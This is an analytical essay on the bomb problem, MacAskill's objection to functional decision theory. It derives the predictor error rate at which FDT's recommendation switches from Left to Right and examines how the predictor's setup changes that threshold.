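# Predictor error rates and doubts about the setup in the bomb problem for functional decision theory

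## The bomb problem and how three decision theories answer it

The bomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. It is one of several puzzles about predictors, beings who forecast an agent's choice and arrange the agent's circumstances accordingly. The philosopher William MacAskill offered it as a counterexample to functional decision theory (FDT) in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in September 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares had put forward FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Many LessWrong readers took the theory seriously, though most academic decision theorists did not.

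An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb. Taking Left sets the bomb off, and the agent will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago decided what to put in Left. She ran a simulation of the agent and predicted that the agent would take the same box as the simulation. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there, and the agent could take Left for free. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases (10⁻²⁴). She also left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

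Finally, the agent is the last person in the universe. It has a happy life and knows that it will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice. It therefore can't justify taking Left as a way to earn admiration for its consistency or rewards from later predictors. Any reason to take Left has to come from this one choice and the prediction of it.

MacAskill does not specify whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left, and the answer affects what the error rate means. For now, we take the prediction to be about what the agent does on seeing the bomb.

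### Newcomb's problem and the three theories

Decision theorists usually introduce the rival theories through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and she has since left.

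Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The agent's choice can't change whether the million is already in box B. In either case, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone, so the CDT agent takes both. Because the predictor can follow this reasoning too, CDT agents usually get only $1,000.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that gives the best expectation when the act itself is treated as evidence. Taking only box B is strong evidence that B is full, so an EDT agent takes B alone and usually gets a million.

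According to FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The agent therefore compares what would follow if its current reasoning ended in "take B alone" with what would follow if it ended in "take both". Because the predictor worked from a model of that same reasoning, the agent supposes that her forecast varies with the conclusion it reaches, and it takes B alone.

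FDT and EDT agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree in another case. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains because smokers tend to have the lesion, so smoking is evidence of having it. CDT and FDT agents smoke because abstaining does not remove the lesion, and the lesion, unlike a predictor's action, does not depend on a prediction of what the agent will decide.

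Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between a decision and a prediction of it *subjunctive dependence*. They explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one display can be nearly sure of what the other shows, although no signal passes between them, because both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other. A good predictor is related to the agent as one calculator's answer is to the other's. A cosmic ray might strike one of the circuits and cause a mismatch, but that possibility weakens the dependence without destroying it. In the bomb problem, the chance of a mismatch is one in a trillion trillion.

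Subjunctive dependence also includes ordinary causation. If a calculator had shown a different answer, a clerk copying it down would have written that answer instead. FDT therefore keeps the causal links that CDT uses and adds the links that run through a shared computation.

Nobody has a complete account of those extra links. A procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent who imagines its own procedure giving a different output is imagining something impossible. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concede that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of such suppositions and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. MacAskill strongly criticises FDT on this point elsewhere in his essay. For the bomb problem, though, he uses the suppositions that FDT's proponents favour, and a predictor who simulates the agent is a very clear example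 of subjunctive dependence.

### Three answers to the bomb

The CDT agent takes Right. The bomb is already in Left and the agent can't remove it, so taking Left would cause a slow death, while taking Right costs $100.

The EDT agent also takes Right. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see into box B, so its choice is evidence about the contents. Here, once the agent accepts that it sees a bomb in Left, its choice is no further evidence about what Left contains, and taking Left would be evidence that it will burn.

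Under FDT, the agent takes Left. If its procedure output "Left" on seeing a bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have output "Left" too, so the predictor would have left that box empty and the agent would have kept its $100. If the procedure output "Right", there would be a bomb in Left and the agent would pay $100 to take Right. The agent chooses Left because the first outcome is better, but the bomb is actually there, so the agent burns.

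Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the transparent Newcomb problem, a variant due to Gary Drescher, explains how an agent who can see a bomb comes to reason about a box without one. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million in B. CDT and EDT agents update on what they see, treat the million as settled, and take both boxes. An FDT agent instead uses what it sees to identify which output it is deciding, namely its procedure's output on seeing a full box. It then works out what would follow from each possible output, including whether it would have seen a full box at all. If the procedure were to output "take both" on seeing the million, the predictor would probably have left B empty, so the agent leaves the $1,000 in A.

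Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking only one box, even when the million is visible, on the ground that it earns more money. Agents who would take both boxes on seeing the million rarely get to see it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would commit to taking one box if offered the chance beforehand, and they see no reason why an agent should need a physical binding to act as it would have committed to act.

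The bomb problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, but an FDT agent who sees the bomb is in the rare case where the predictor got it wrong, and the agent dies if it follows the theory. With the transparent boxes, an FDT agent who sees the million is in the ordinary case where she got it right, and it gives up only an extra $1,000 on top of the million. MacAskill's example is therefore a much harder case for the theory.

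### Acts and policies

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that in their preferred formulation of FDT the agent compares policies; they mostly write about single acts because the difference does not affect their examples. In the bomb problem there are two things the agent might observe, a bomb in Left or an empty Left, and two policies worth comparing:

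- The *Left-taking policy*: take Left whether or not a bomb is in it.
- The *Right-taking policy*: take Right and pay the fee if there is a bomb in Left, and take Left for free if it is empty.

They differ only in what the agent does when it sees a bomb. (A policy of paying $100 to avoid an empty box has nothing to recommend it.)

In most of life, it makes no difference whether an agent chooses a policy in advance or observes its situation first and then chooses an act. An exchange over MacAskill's essay shows why. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, told him that FDT should do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior", meaning the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, tastes both, and finds the hummus nicer. He argued that, going by the prior,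 this person should still order avocado, which is absurd. But a reply beneath the essay points out that the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior is "order whichever I turn out to like", which leads this person to order hummus. Choosing a policy and choosing an act lead to different behavior only in special cases. The bomb problem is one of them, because what the agent sees depends on a prediction of what it would do on seeing it.

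*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly breaks FDT into an unusual notion of causality, which allows for subjunctive dependence, and *updatelessness*, which means evaluating a decision rule without first conditioning on the current observation. A theorist can accept the notion of causality and still condition on what the agent has seen, so it helps to distinguish two versions of FDT. The *updating version* conditions on what the agent has observed before comparing acts, while the *policy version* compares whole policies from the agent's position before the observation. The argument for Left given above belongs to the policy version because it never conditions on the bomb.

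### The objection, and two questions about the numbers

MacAskill objects that an agent in this position knows what each box will do and should take the better one. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. Right yields more than Left, but FDT recommends Left, so FDT violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must obey. He anticipates the reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything empirical. He answers that a proposition in the agent's evidence has probability 1 for that agent, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his objection just as well.

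Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, had already made much the same complaint about milder cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose otherwise. He calls refusing insane, while Yudkowsky and Soares call paying irrational, and he acknowledges that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

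FDT's defenders answer MacAskill by appealing to the stated odds. One commenter under his essay compares the burning agent to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. The gambler now knows the outcome, but that doesn't make it a bad bet. By the terms of the problem, an agent with a policy of taking Left will almost never meet a bomb, and on this view we should assess the policy. MacAskill instead assesses the act in the situation the agent actually faces. Both sides can agree about what happens to the agent in every case and still disagree about which assessment should guide it.

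The gambler's defence depends on the predictor's error rate being very low. If the predictor erred one time in ten, a policy of taking Left would mean accepting a serious risk of burning to death to save $100, and FDT would not recommend it to anyone who valued their life in the usual way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar dependence on accuracy in their blackmail case, where the FDT agent defies a sufficiently accurate blackmailer and pays a less accurate one. In the bomb problem, there should likewise be a flip point, an error rate between one in a trillion trillion and one in ten at which FDT's recommendation changes from Left to Right. This raises the questions of where the flip point lies and what it depends on.

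It is also unclear whether an agent who sees the bomb should keep believing what it was told about the predictor. An agent who would take Right should expect a bomb in Left, since the predictor puts bombs there for such agents. For an agent who would take Left, the chance of seeing one was supposed to be one in a trillion trillion. Another commenter under MacAskill's essay remarked that the agent is more probably misinformed about the predictor than facing such a rare error. The agent must have learned about the simulation and the failure rate somehow, and hardly any source of information is reliable to one part in a trillion trillion.

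## Calculating the error rate at which the verdict changes

The policy version of FDT compares the two policies from before the agent looks into Left and prefers the one with the lower average loss, so its verdict changes at the error rate where the two averages are equal. Let ε be the error rate, meaning the probability that the predictor is wrong about what the agent does on seeing the bomb. Let c be the $100 fee, and let D be the loss from burning to death, measured on the same scale.

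Suppose the agent has the Left-taking policy. With probability 1 − ε, the predictor forecasts this correctly and leaves the box empty, and the agent pays nothing. With probability ε, she wrongly predicts Right and plants a bomb. The agent sees it, takes Left anyway and loses D. The average cost is

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D = εD.

Now suppose the agent has the Right-taking policy. With probability 1 − ε, the predictor correctly forecasts Right and puts a bomb in Left, so the agent pays c to take the other box. With probability ε, she wrongly predicts Left. The box is then empty and the agent takes it for free, so her mistake saves it $100. The average cost is

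(1 − ε) × c + ε × 0 = (1 − ε)c.

FDT recommends Left as long as εD is less than (1 − ε)c. Adding εc to both sides turns this into ε(c + D) < c, and dividing by c + D gives the flip point:

ε* = c / (c + D).

FDT recommends Left when the error rate is below ε* and Right when it is above ε*. At ε*, the odds of an error, ε* to 1 − ε*, equal the ratio of the fee to the loss.

A small loss makes this easy to check. If D were only $1,000, the flip point would be 100/1,100, or about 9%. With a predictor who errs 5% of the time, the Left-taking policy costs $50 on average and the Right-taking policy $95, so Left is better. With one who errs 10% of the time, the averages are $100 and $90, and Right is better. Larger losses push the flip point down almost in proportion:

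| Loss (D) | Flip point (ε*) | Average cost of the Left-taking policy at ε = 10⁻²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 11 (about 9%) | $10⁻²¹ |
| $10 million | about 1 in 100,000 | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 10 million | $10⁻¹⁵ |
| $1 trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | $10⁻¹² |
| $10²⁶ | about 1 in 10²⁴ | $100 |

The last row gives the figures for the predictor in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. At her error rate, the Right-taking policy costs almost exactly $100, and the Left-taking policy costs as much only if burning to death is as bad as losing about $10²⁶. If burning to death is less bad than that, FDT recommends Left.

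Following FDT except when there is a bomb in Left, and taking Right in that case, is the same as the Right-taking policy. One critic proposed this exception in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to MacAskill on LessWrong. The predictor forecasts what the agent does on seeing a bomb, and an agent who makes this exception takes Right, so the predictor nearly always plants the bomb and the agent nearly always pays the fee. A defender of FDT in the thread compared the average costs of the two policies. If life is worth $1,000,000, the Left-taking policy costs $10⁻¹⁸ on average, so the exception is worth making only if the predictor would plant a bomb for such an agent less than once in 10²⁰ cases.

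FDT's verdict switches abruptly at ε*, but any theory that compares expected values has switches like this. When D is $10 million and ε is at the flip point, both policies have an expected cost of just under $100, so an agent who slightly misjudges the error rate and picks the wrong policy loses almost nothing in expectation. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects elsewhere that FDT's advice can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world, but that objection concerns the vague boundary between a predictor and a mere statistical regularity.

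### Two kinds of error

A single error rate covers two different mistakes, and they matter to different agents. Let α be the probability that the predictor wrongly predicts Right for an agent who would take Left. Let β be the probability that she wrongly predicts Left for an agent who would take Right. The Left-taking policy now costs αD and the Right-taking policy (1 − β)c, so FDT recommends Left when

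α < (1 − β)c / D.

Setting α and β both equal to ε gives back the earlier formula.

The verdict depends much more on α than on the predictor's error rate for Right-takers. With a loss of $10 million and a predictor who never errs about Right-takers, the critical value of α is 1 in 100,000. If she errs about them half the time, they pay the fee half as often, and the critical value falls only to 1 in 200,000. By contrast, raising α from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the average cost of the Left-taking policy from $10 to $10,000.

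So FDT could still recommend Left even if the predictor were very bad at recognising Right-takers. With α at 10⁻²⁴ and the same $10 million loss, Right becomes the better policy only if she correctly identifies Right-takers less than once in 10¹⁹ cases. But if she is nearly perfect about Right-takers and wrong about one Left-taker in a thousand, taking Left is far too dangerous. Anyone who cites "one in a trillion trillion" in support of taking Left is therefore assuming that α, the rate of errors about Left-takers, is that low, whether or not the figure also covers other errors.

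### Putting a price on death

Governments routinely need a figure for D to decide how much to spend on safer roads and medicines. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for the US Department of Health and Human Services, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

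At the official value of $14.2 million per death, the flip point is about 1 in 142,000. Kearsley's low and high estimates give about 1 in 66,000 and 1 in 215,000. Burning slowly is presumably worse than the deaths these figures cover, and MacAskill's agent would also lose a happy life. If we multiply the official value by a thousand to allow for this, the flip point falls to 1 in 142 million, which is still almost sixteen orders of magnitude above the problem's error rate of 10⁻²⁴. For the verdict to change at that error rate, the loss would have to be $10²⁶, equivalent to about seven billion billion deaths at the official value.

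The official value of a statistical life works well for comparing policies. At the error rate where the verdict changes, an agent who has not yet looked is in effect deciding whether to pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-142,000 chance of burning to death, and economists infer the value from trades like that. It works much less well for an agent who is standing in front of the bomb, because someone who pays $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death will not agree to be burned to death tomorrow for $14.2 million, and probably not for any sum.

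This refusal is compatible with a finite D. Suppose that, for some agent, losing $100 is a loss of 1 and burning to death is a loss of 142,000, and that no fortune would improve its life by more than 10,000. No payment could then compensate it for certain death. Yet it should run a one-in-a-million risk of death to save $100, because the risk carries an expected loss of 0.142, while the fee is a loss of 1. The formula needs the ratio of D to c, which is how many times worse burning is than paying the fee, and for this agent that ratio is 142,000.

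### Infinite and unbounded losses

Some people think that their own death has infinite disvalue. In the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, the critic who proposed the exception asked why he should value his life finitely at all, and was told that FDT takes Right if he values it infinitely. This follows from the formula, since ε* falls towards zero as D grows without limit, and if D is infinite, any positive error rate gives the Left-taking policy an infinite average loss. An objector who insists on an infinite loss therefore no longer has a counterexample, because FDT then recommends Right at 10⁻²⁴, just as CDT and EDT do.

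The reply in the thread added that an infinite D would also leave the agent unable to rank its acts, because every act carries some chance of death and so would have an infinite expected loss. The agent could instead minimise its chance of dying first and consider money only to break ties. It would then take Right, but it would also give up everything it owned for the slightest reduction in risk. Such preferences violate the *continuity axiom* of standard expected utility theory, which here requires the agent to accept some sufficiently small chance of death for $100.

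Losses might instead all be finite but have no upper limit. Then for any positive error rate, a large enough loss makes FDT recommend Right. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, the loss must exceed $10²⁶, and at 10⁻³⁰ it must exceed $10³². Someone who finds it absurd to burn to save $100 may find it equally absurd to pay $100 to avoid a 10⁻³⁰ chance of any loss, however large.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that this discomfort is hard to escape. The paper calls a theory *negatively reckless* if, for any finite loss and any positive probability, risking some larger finite loss at that probability is worse than suffering the smaller loss for certain. Expected value theory with unbounded losses has this property. A theory without it must either be *negatively timid*, meaning that in some cases no increase in the size of a loss can outweigh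 a slight reduction in its probability, or reject transitivity, which requires that an option better than B also be better than anything B is better than.

Under expected value theory, being negatively timid means that there is a limit to how bad things can get, so the flip point ε* has a minimum. If nothing could be worse than losing $1 trillion, ε* would never fall below about 1 in 10 billion, and at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ FDT would recommend Left even if the box could bring a million years of torture. Beckstead and Thomas think such limits are at least as implausible as recklessness. In one of their examples, the first option makes 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year if a fair coin lands heads and gives one person an enjoyable day if it lands tails. The second makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads and gives that person two enjoyable days on tails. A theory that has nearly reached its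 limit at 10¹⁰ sufferers may rank the second option higher because of the extra day.

An agent could also ignore very small probabilities. Suppose it disregards any outcome with a probability below one in a billion, except to break ties. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, it then ignores the risk of burning to death and prefers Left for every D, including an infinite one. But the cutoff creates a strange jump, since the risk of a $1 trillion loss counts for nothing when the error rate is just below one in a billion and counts as a $1,000 cost when the rate is just above it. Beckstead and Thomas raise the general version of this problem, which is that near the threshold a tiny change in probability matters more than any difference in the stakes.

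For an ordinary human death, none of these choices changes the verdict at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ unless the death is counted as a loss that is infinite or close to $10²⁶. The choices matter more to someone who wants a verdict for every possible bomb.

### What the fee is worth to the last person alive

The formula also needs a value for c, which is hard to set in MacAskill's story. With nobody else left in the universe, there is nothing to buy, and it isn't clear who would collect the $100. If the money is worthless to the agent, then c = 0 and the flip point is zero. FDT then recommends Right at every positive error rate, because taking Left would risk death to save nothing.

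FDT recommends Left even if the fee matters very little to the agent. If death is valued at $14.2 million and the error rate is 10⁻²⁴, avoiding the fee only has to be worth more than about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars to the agent. Still, the objection to FDT works only if the agent loses something it cares about by taking Right, and money is a poor example of such a loss when the agent has nobody to pay.

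A 2026 rewrite of the problem fixes this by putting a glitter bomb in the Right box. Taking Right covers the agent and its living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. Kearsley's default value for an hour of unpaid time is $20.27, so five hours of cleaning cost about $101. The earlier figures therefore hardly change.

That hourly value comes from wages, which also mean little at the end of the universe, but the agent can compare the outcomes in hours of life instead. Kearsley gives a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy as 40.7 years, or roughly 357,000 hours. If five hours of cleaning are as bad as losing five hours of life, and dying means losing all 357,000, the flip point is about 1 in 71,000. The true flip point should be lower, because cleaning is surely less bad than being dead for as long, and burning to death is also agonizing. Even so, this estimate, which uses no dollar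 values, is close to the official one.

### Two billion agents

In the forum debate, one commenter defended FDT by imagining two billion agents who each face the bomb problem every day. Half of them would take Left when they see a note that predicts Right, and the other half would take Right. They would all take Left if the note predicts Left or there is no note. The commenter estimated that the Right-takers would each pay more than $30,000 a year and the Left-takers nothing. By the same estimate, deaths would be about equally rare in both groups, at one every few trillion years.

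The money figures are right. A Right-taker pays $100 on nearly all 365 days, which comes to about $36,500 a year, or about $36.5 trillion for the whole group.

The figure for deaths is correct only for the Left-takers. A billion of them face 3.65 × 10¹¹ predictions a year, so at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ the predictor makes a mistake about once every 2.7 trillion years. A Left-taker then finds a bomb in the Left box, takes the box anyway, and burns to death.

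The predictor errs just as often about Right-takers, but none of them die. When she wrongly predicts Left, she leaves the Left box empty, and the Right-taker can take it for free. Otherwise, Right-takers see a bomb there and leave it alone. The two groups could have equal death rates only if Right-takers sometimes took the Left box by accident when it held a bomb, and they would then be failing to carry out their policy.

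Another participant answered that a third group, who take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, would be best off. But the commenter's Right-takers already follow this policy.

After the correction, the Left-takers still save $36.5 trillion a year, but they lose one member every 2.7 trillion years, which works out to about $10²⁶ saved per death. This matches the $10²⁶ in the table because the flip point is the error rate at which the fees avoided per death equal the disvalue of a death. If the predictor instead erred once in 100,000 cases, about 3.65 million Left-takers would die in the first year, and the group would save only about $10 million per death. That is less than the official value of a life, so under FDT they should all take Right.

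### Why the error rate makes no difference to CDT and EDT

A CDT agent who has seen the bomb compares only D with c. The error rate doesn't enter the comparison, because it describes how the bomb came to be there, and the agent's act can't change that.

The error rate doesn't affect an EDT agent's verdict either, though for a different reason. Before looking, the agent would treat its own disposition as strong evidence about the box, with the strength depending on ε. Once it has seen the bomb, its probability of burning if it takes Left is 1, whether the predictor errs half the time or once in a trillion trillion cases. A low ε still gives the agent reason to expect that it will take Right, but doesn't change the outcome of taking either box.

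All three theories therefore agree whenever the error rate is above ε*. With death at the official value, they disagree only about predictors who err less than about once in 142,000 cases. CDT and EDT do not dispute the averages. If a CDT agent could bind itself to a policy before the predictor ran her simulation, its choice would affect her prediction, so it would calculate the same two costs and find the same threshold.

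FDT recommends Left only when εD is less than (1 − ε)c, so the average loss from the risk it recommends is always smaller than the fee.

### A predictor who never errs

If ε = 0, the Left-taking policy costs nothing and the Right-taking policy costs $100, so FDT recommends Left. For any finite loss from burning, the earlier averages approach these values as ε shrinks. But when ε is exactly zero, nobody burns. A predictor that can't be wrong never plants a bomb for an agent with the Left-taking policy, so that agent never sees one.

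So three statements can't all be true: the predictor is perfect, she predicted Right and planted a bomb, and the agent who sees the bomb takes Left. A defender of FDT made much the same point in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. The critic asked what would happen if the agent was about to take Right, but a cosmic ray struck its brain and made it grab Left. The bomb would go off, but the predictor would have failed to foresee the agent's action, so her error rate would not be zero.

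If the predictor is perfect, every theory has trouble evaluating the choice to take Left after seeing the bomb. A CDT agent supposes that the bomb would go off, which contradicts the predictor's perfection. An FDT agent supposes that the predictor would have foreseen its choice and left the box empty, which contradicts the agent's observation of the bomb. EDT needs the probability of burning given that there is a bomb and the agent takes Left, but that combination has probability zero, so the usual formula divides zero by zero.

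Abram Demski argued in his comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay that a case like the bomb problem needs either prior uncertainty, in the form of a failure rate, or a perfect predictor, which raises the question of how to reason about logically impossible decisions. If there is a failure rate, the case for Left doesn't require supposing anything logically impossible. Demski pointed out that one can draw the problem as a game tree for a single player, and that FDT recommends the strategy with the best expected result over the whole tree. CDT's recommendation comes from requiring that the player also choose best at each point it might reach, however improbable that point was at the start. If there is no failure rate, no agent ever burns by following FDT, so the critic is objecting to FDT's advice for a situation that its followers can't be in.

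## Establishing what the stated error rate measures

The flip point c / (c + D) assumes that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and that her error rate holds for agents who would take Left on seeing one. MacAskill writes only that she has "a failure rate of only 1 in a trillion trillion", which confirms neither assumption. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* called the case "a bit underdefined", and another asked, "What is the predictor predicting?" On one possible answer, FDT recommends Right at every error rate above zero, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

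### If the simulation sees a bomb

Suppose the predictor shows the simulated agent a bomb in Left and a note predicting Right, then watches which box it takes. She plants a real bomb only if the simulation takes Right. A real agent who finds a bomb sees exactly what the simulation saw, so the two will make the same choice unless something goes wrong. The flip-point formula describes this arrangement.

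MacAskill probably assumed that the simulation faced the same choice as the agent. He explains FDT's verdict by saying that if the agent's algorithm were to output "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, which follows only if the choice was the same.

An agent who sees a bomb might then wonder whether it is the simulation. One commenter under MacAskill's essay argued that it almost certainly is, and should therefore take Left. But the probability depends on the agent's policy. Suppose that before looking, the agent thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent sees one with probability ε, so an agent that sees a bomb has a chance of ε / (1 + ε), or about 10⁻²⁴, of being real. If it would take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, and the chance of being real is about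 one half.

Another commenter pointed out that a selfish agent could accept all this and still take Right. If it is the simulation, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so the choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will burn it. The commenter added that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world regardless of which copy the agent turns out to be. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The commenter agreed but said that this person had made no such commitment, which brought them back to the disagreement over whether to assess the policy or the act.

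FDT's case for Left doesn't depend on the possibility that the agent is a simulation. In another discussion, a participant replaced the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. The agent then has no particular reason to suspect that it is a simulation, but the prediction still depends on its decision procedure, so the two policies have the same average costs as before.

### If the simulation sees an empty box

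Suppose instead that the predictor shows the simulated agent an empty Left box. A sensible agent would not pay $100 to avoid an empty box, so the simulation takes Left regardless of what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The predictor therefore leaves Left empty for everyone unless she makes a mistake. The agent finds a bomb with probability ε under either policy.

The Left-taking policy now costs εD on average. The Right-taking policy costs εc, because the agent pays the fee only when a mistake has put a bomb in the box. The difference is ε(D − c), which is positive for every ε above zero as long as burning is worse than paying. There is therefore no flip point, and FDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ and a loss of $10 million, Left-taking costs $10⁻¹⁷ on average and Right-taking costs $10⁻²², so Right-taking still costs less, though both amounts are tiny.

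The commenter who raised the selfish agent also made this point about the empty box. An agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. The agent's response to a bomb did not influence her prediction, so the agent has no reason to take the box with the bomb and burn.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common for both policies. They might not be if the cause of the simulation's malfunctions is related to how the agent treats bombs. But with a $10 million loss, Right remains the better policy unless Right-takers face bombs placed by mistake at least 100,000 times as often as Left-takers do.

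Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the simulation saw a bomb or an empty box, and before looking gives probability w to the bomb. The policy of taking Left has an expected cost of εD in either case. The policy of taking Right costs about wc when ε is small, because the agent nearly always pays if the simulation saw a bomb and hardly ever pays if it didn't. FDT therefore recommends Left when ε is below about wc / D. If w is 1 in 1,000 and the loss D is $10 million, that threshold is 1 in 100 million. At an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, w would have to be below 10⁻¹⁹ for FDT to recommend Right.

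So a defender of FDT can't escape MacAskill's objection just by pointing out that his wording is ambiguous. The defender would have to make the agent practically certain that the simulation saw an empty box.

### If the predictor forecasts the act itself

Taken literally, MacAskill's description doesn't perfectly fit either arrangement. The predictor forecast "whether you would choose Left or Right", which sounds like a forecast of what the agent will actually do. But that may depend on whether the agent finds a note predicting Right, and what the note says depends on the forecast. One commenter complained that this is circular, because the predictor would have to know her forecast before making it.

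She can get round this by looking for a forecast that will come true once she acts on it. She works out what the agent would do if she forecast Left and left the box empty, and what it would do if she forecast Right and planted a bomb. There are four possible patterns:

| What the agent does | Forecast of Left (empty box) | Forecast of Right (bomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left in both cases | Comes true | Proves false |
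| Takes Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb | Comes true | Comes true |
| Takes Right in both cases | Proves false | Comes true |
| Takes Right if Left is empty and Left if it holds a bomb | Proves false | Proves false |

If an agent's policy is to take Left (the top row), the predictor can make only one accurate forecast. If she makes the wrong one with probability ε, the policy's expected loss is εD, as before.

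With an agent who has the Right-taking policy, in the row below, she can't go wrong. If she forecasts Left, the agent finds an empty box and takes it. If she forecasts Right, the agent finds a bomb and pays to avoid it. Both forecasts fulfil themselves, so even perfect accuracy does not determine which one she makes. Let π be the probability that she forecasts Right for such an agent. The Right-taking policy then costs πc, and FDT recommends Left when εD is less than πc. The flip point is

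ε* = πc / D.

If the predictor always forecasts Right for these agents, the flip point is almost exactly the standard one. If she forecasts Right for only one in a thousand of them and the loss is $10 million, the flip point is 1 in 100 million.

MacAskill's story doesn't specify π. Someone in the forum debate imagined a predictor who checks whether a note predicting Right leads the agent to take Right, sees that it does, and stops there, which would make π equal to 1. Another predictor might forecast Left whenever she could do so truthfully. Then π would be zero, Right-takers would never pay, and FDT would recommend Right at every positive error rate. But at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, FDT would recommend Right only if she forecast Right for fewer than one Right-taker in 10¹⁹.

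The agent in the bottom row defeats any predictor who forecasts the act itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a similar case. Researchers ask a machine what a man, Bob, will do if they show him its prediction, and Bob tries to do the opposite of what it predicts. Either the prediction is wrong or Bob fails to do the opposite. In the bomb problem, the open box shows the agent what the predictor forecast, even without a note. If she forecasts Left, the contrary agent takes Right and pays $100, even though Left is empty. If she forecasts Right, it takes Left, which contains the bomb. Learning more about this agent wouldn't help her, because neither forecast would come true.

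Like a contrary agent, an agent that always takes Left would make a forecast of Right false by taking the bomb. But it would make a forecast of Left true, and a competent predictor will arrive at that forecast.

The predictor can predict even the contrary agent if she forecasts what it would do on seeing a bomb. She predicts that it would take Left, so she leaves that box empty. The agent then takes Right and pays needlessly, but her forecast was still correct, because it was about how the agent would respond to a bomb.

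### Two attempts from July 2026 to settle the question

In July 2026, a defender of FDT argued that the note shows what kind of predictor the problem needs. A predictor who simulates the agent's actual situation has to include the note in the simulation, so she must write it first. But she decides whether to plant the bomb only after running the simulation, so the agent can't learn anything about the bomb from the note. For the note to be informative, she has to forecast counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. For example, she could model an agent who reads the note, then leave both the note and a bomb if that agent would take Right, and neither if it would take Left.

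This is a good argument against a predictor who runs a single simulation of the agent's actual situation. It applies to the visible bomb as well as to the note, so removing the note wouldn't help. But it doesn't establish the standard flip point, because a predictor could model the agent once with a bomb and once with an empty box, choose a forecast that will come true, and then write an informative note. This predictor would also model situations that may never arise, but FDT's flip point would be πc / D.

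The post also reverses MacAskill's payoff rule, putting a bomb in Left if the predictor forecast Left. Under that rule, an agent with the Left-taking policy would nearly always burn, and no theory would recommend it. This seems to be a slip, because the author gets the rule right when comparing the problem with ransomware. In that case, the attacker encrypts a company's data only if it expects the company to pay. The comparison also suggests why a predictor might care about the agent's response to a bomb, since an extortionist wants to know what a victim would do once attacked.

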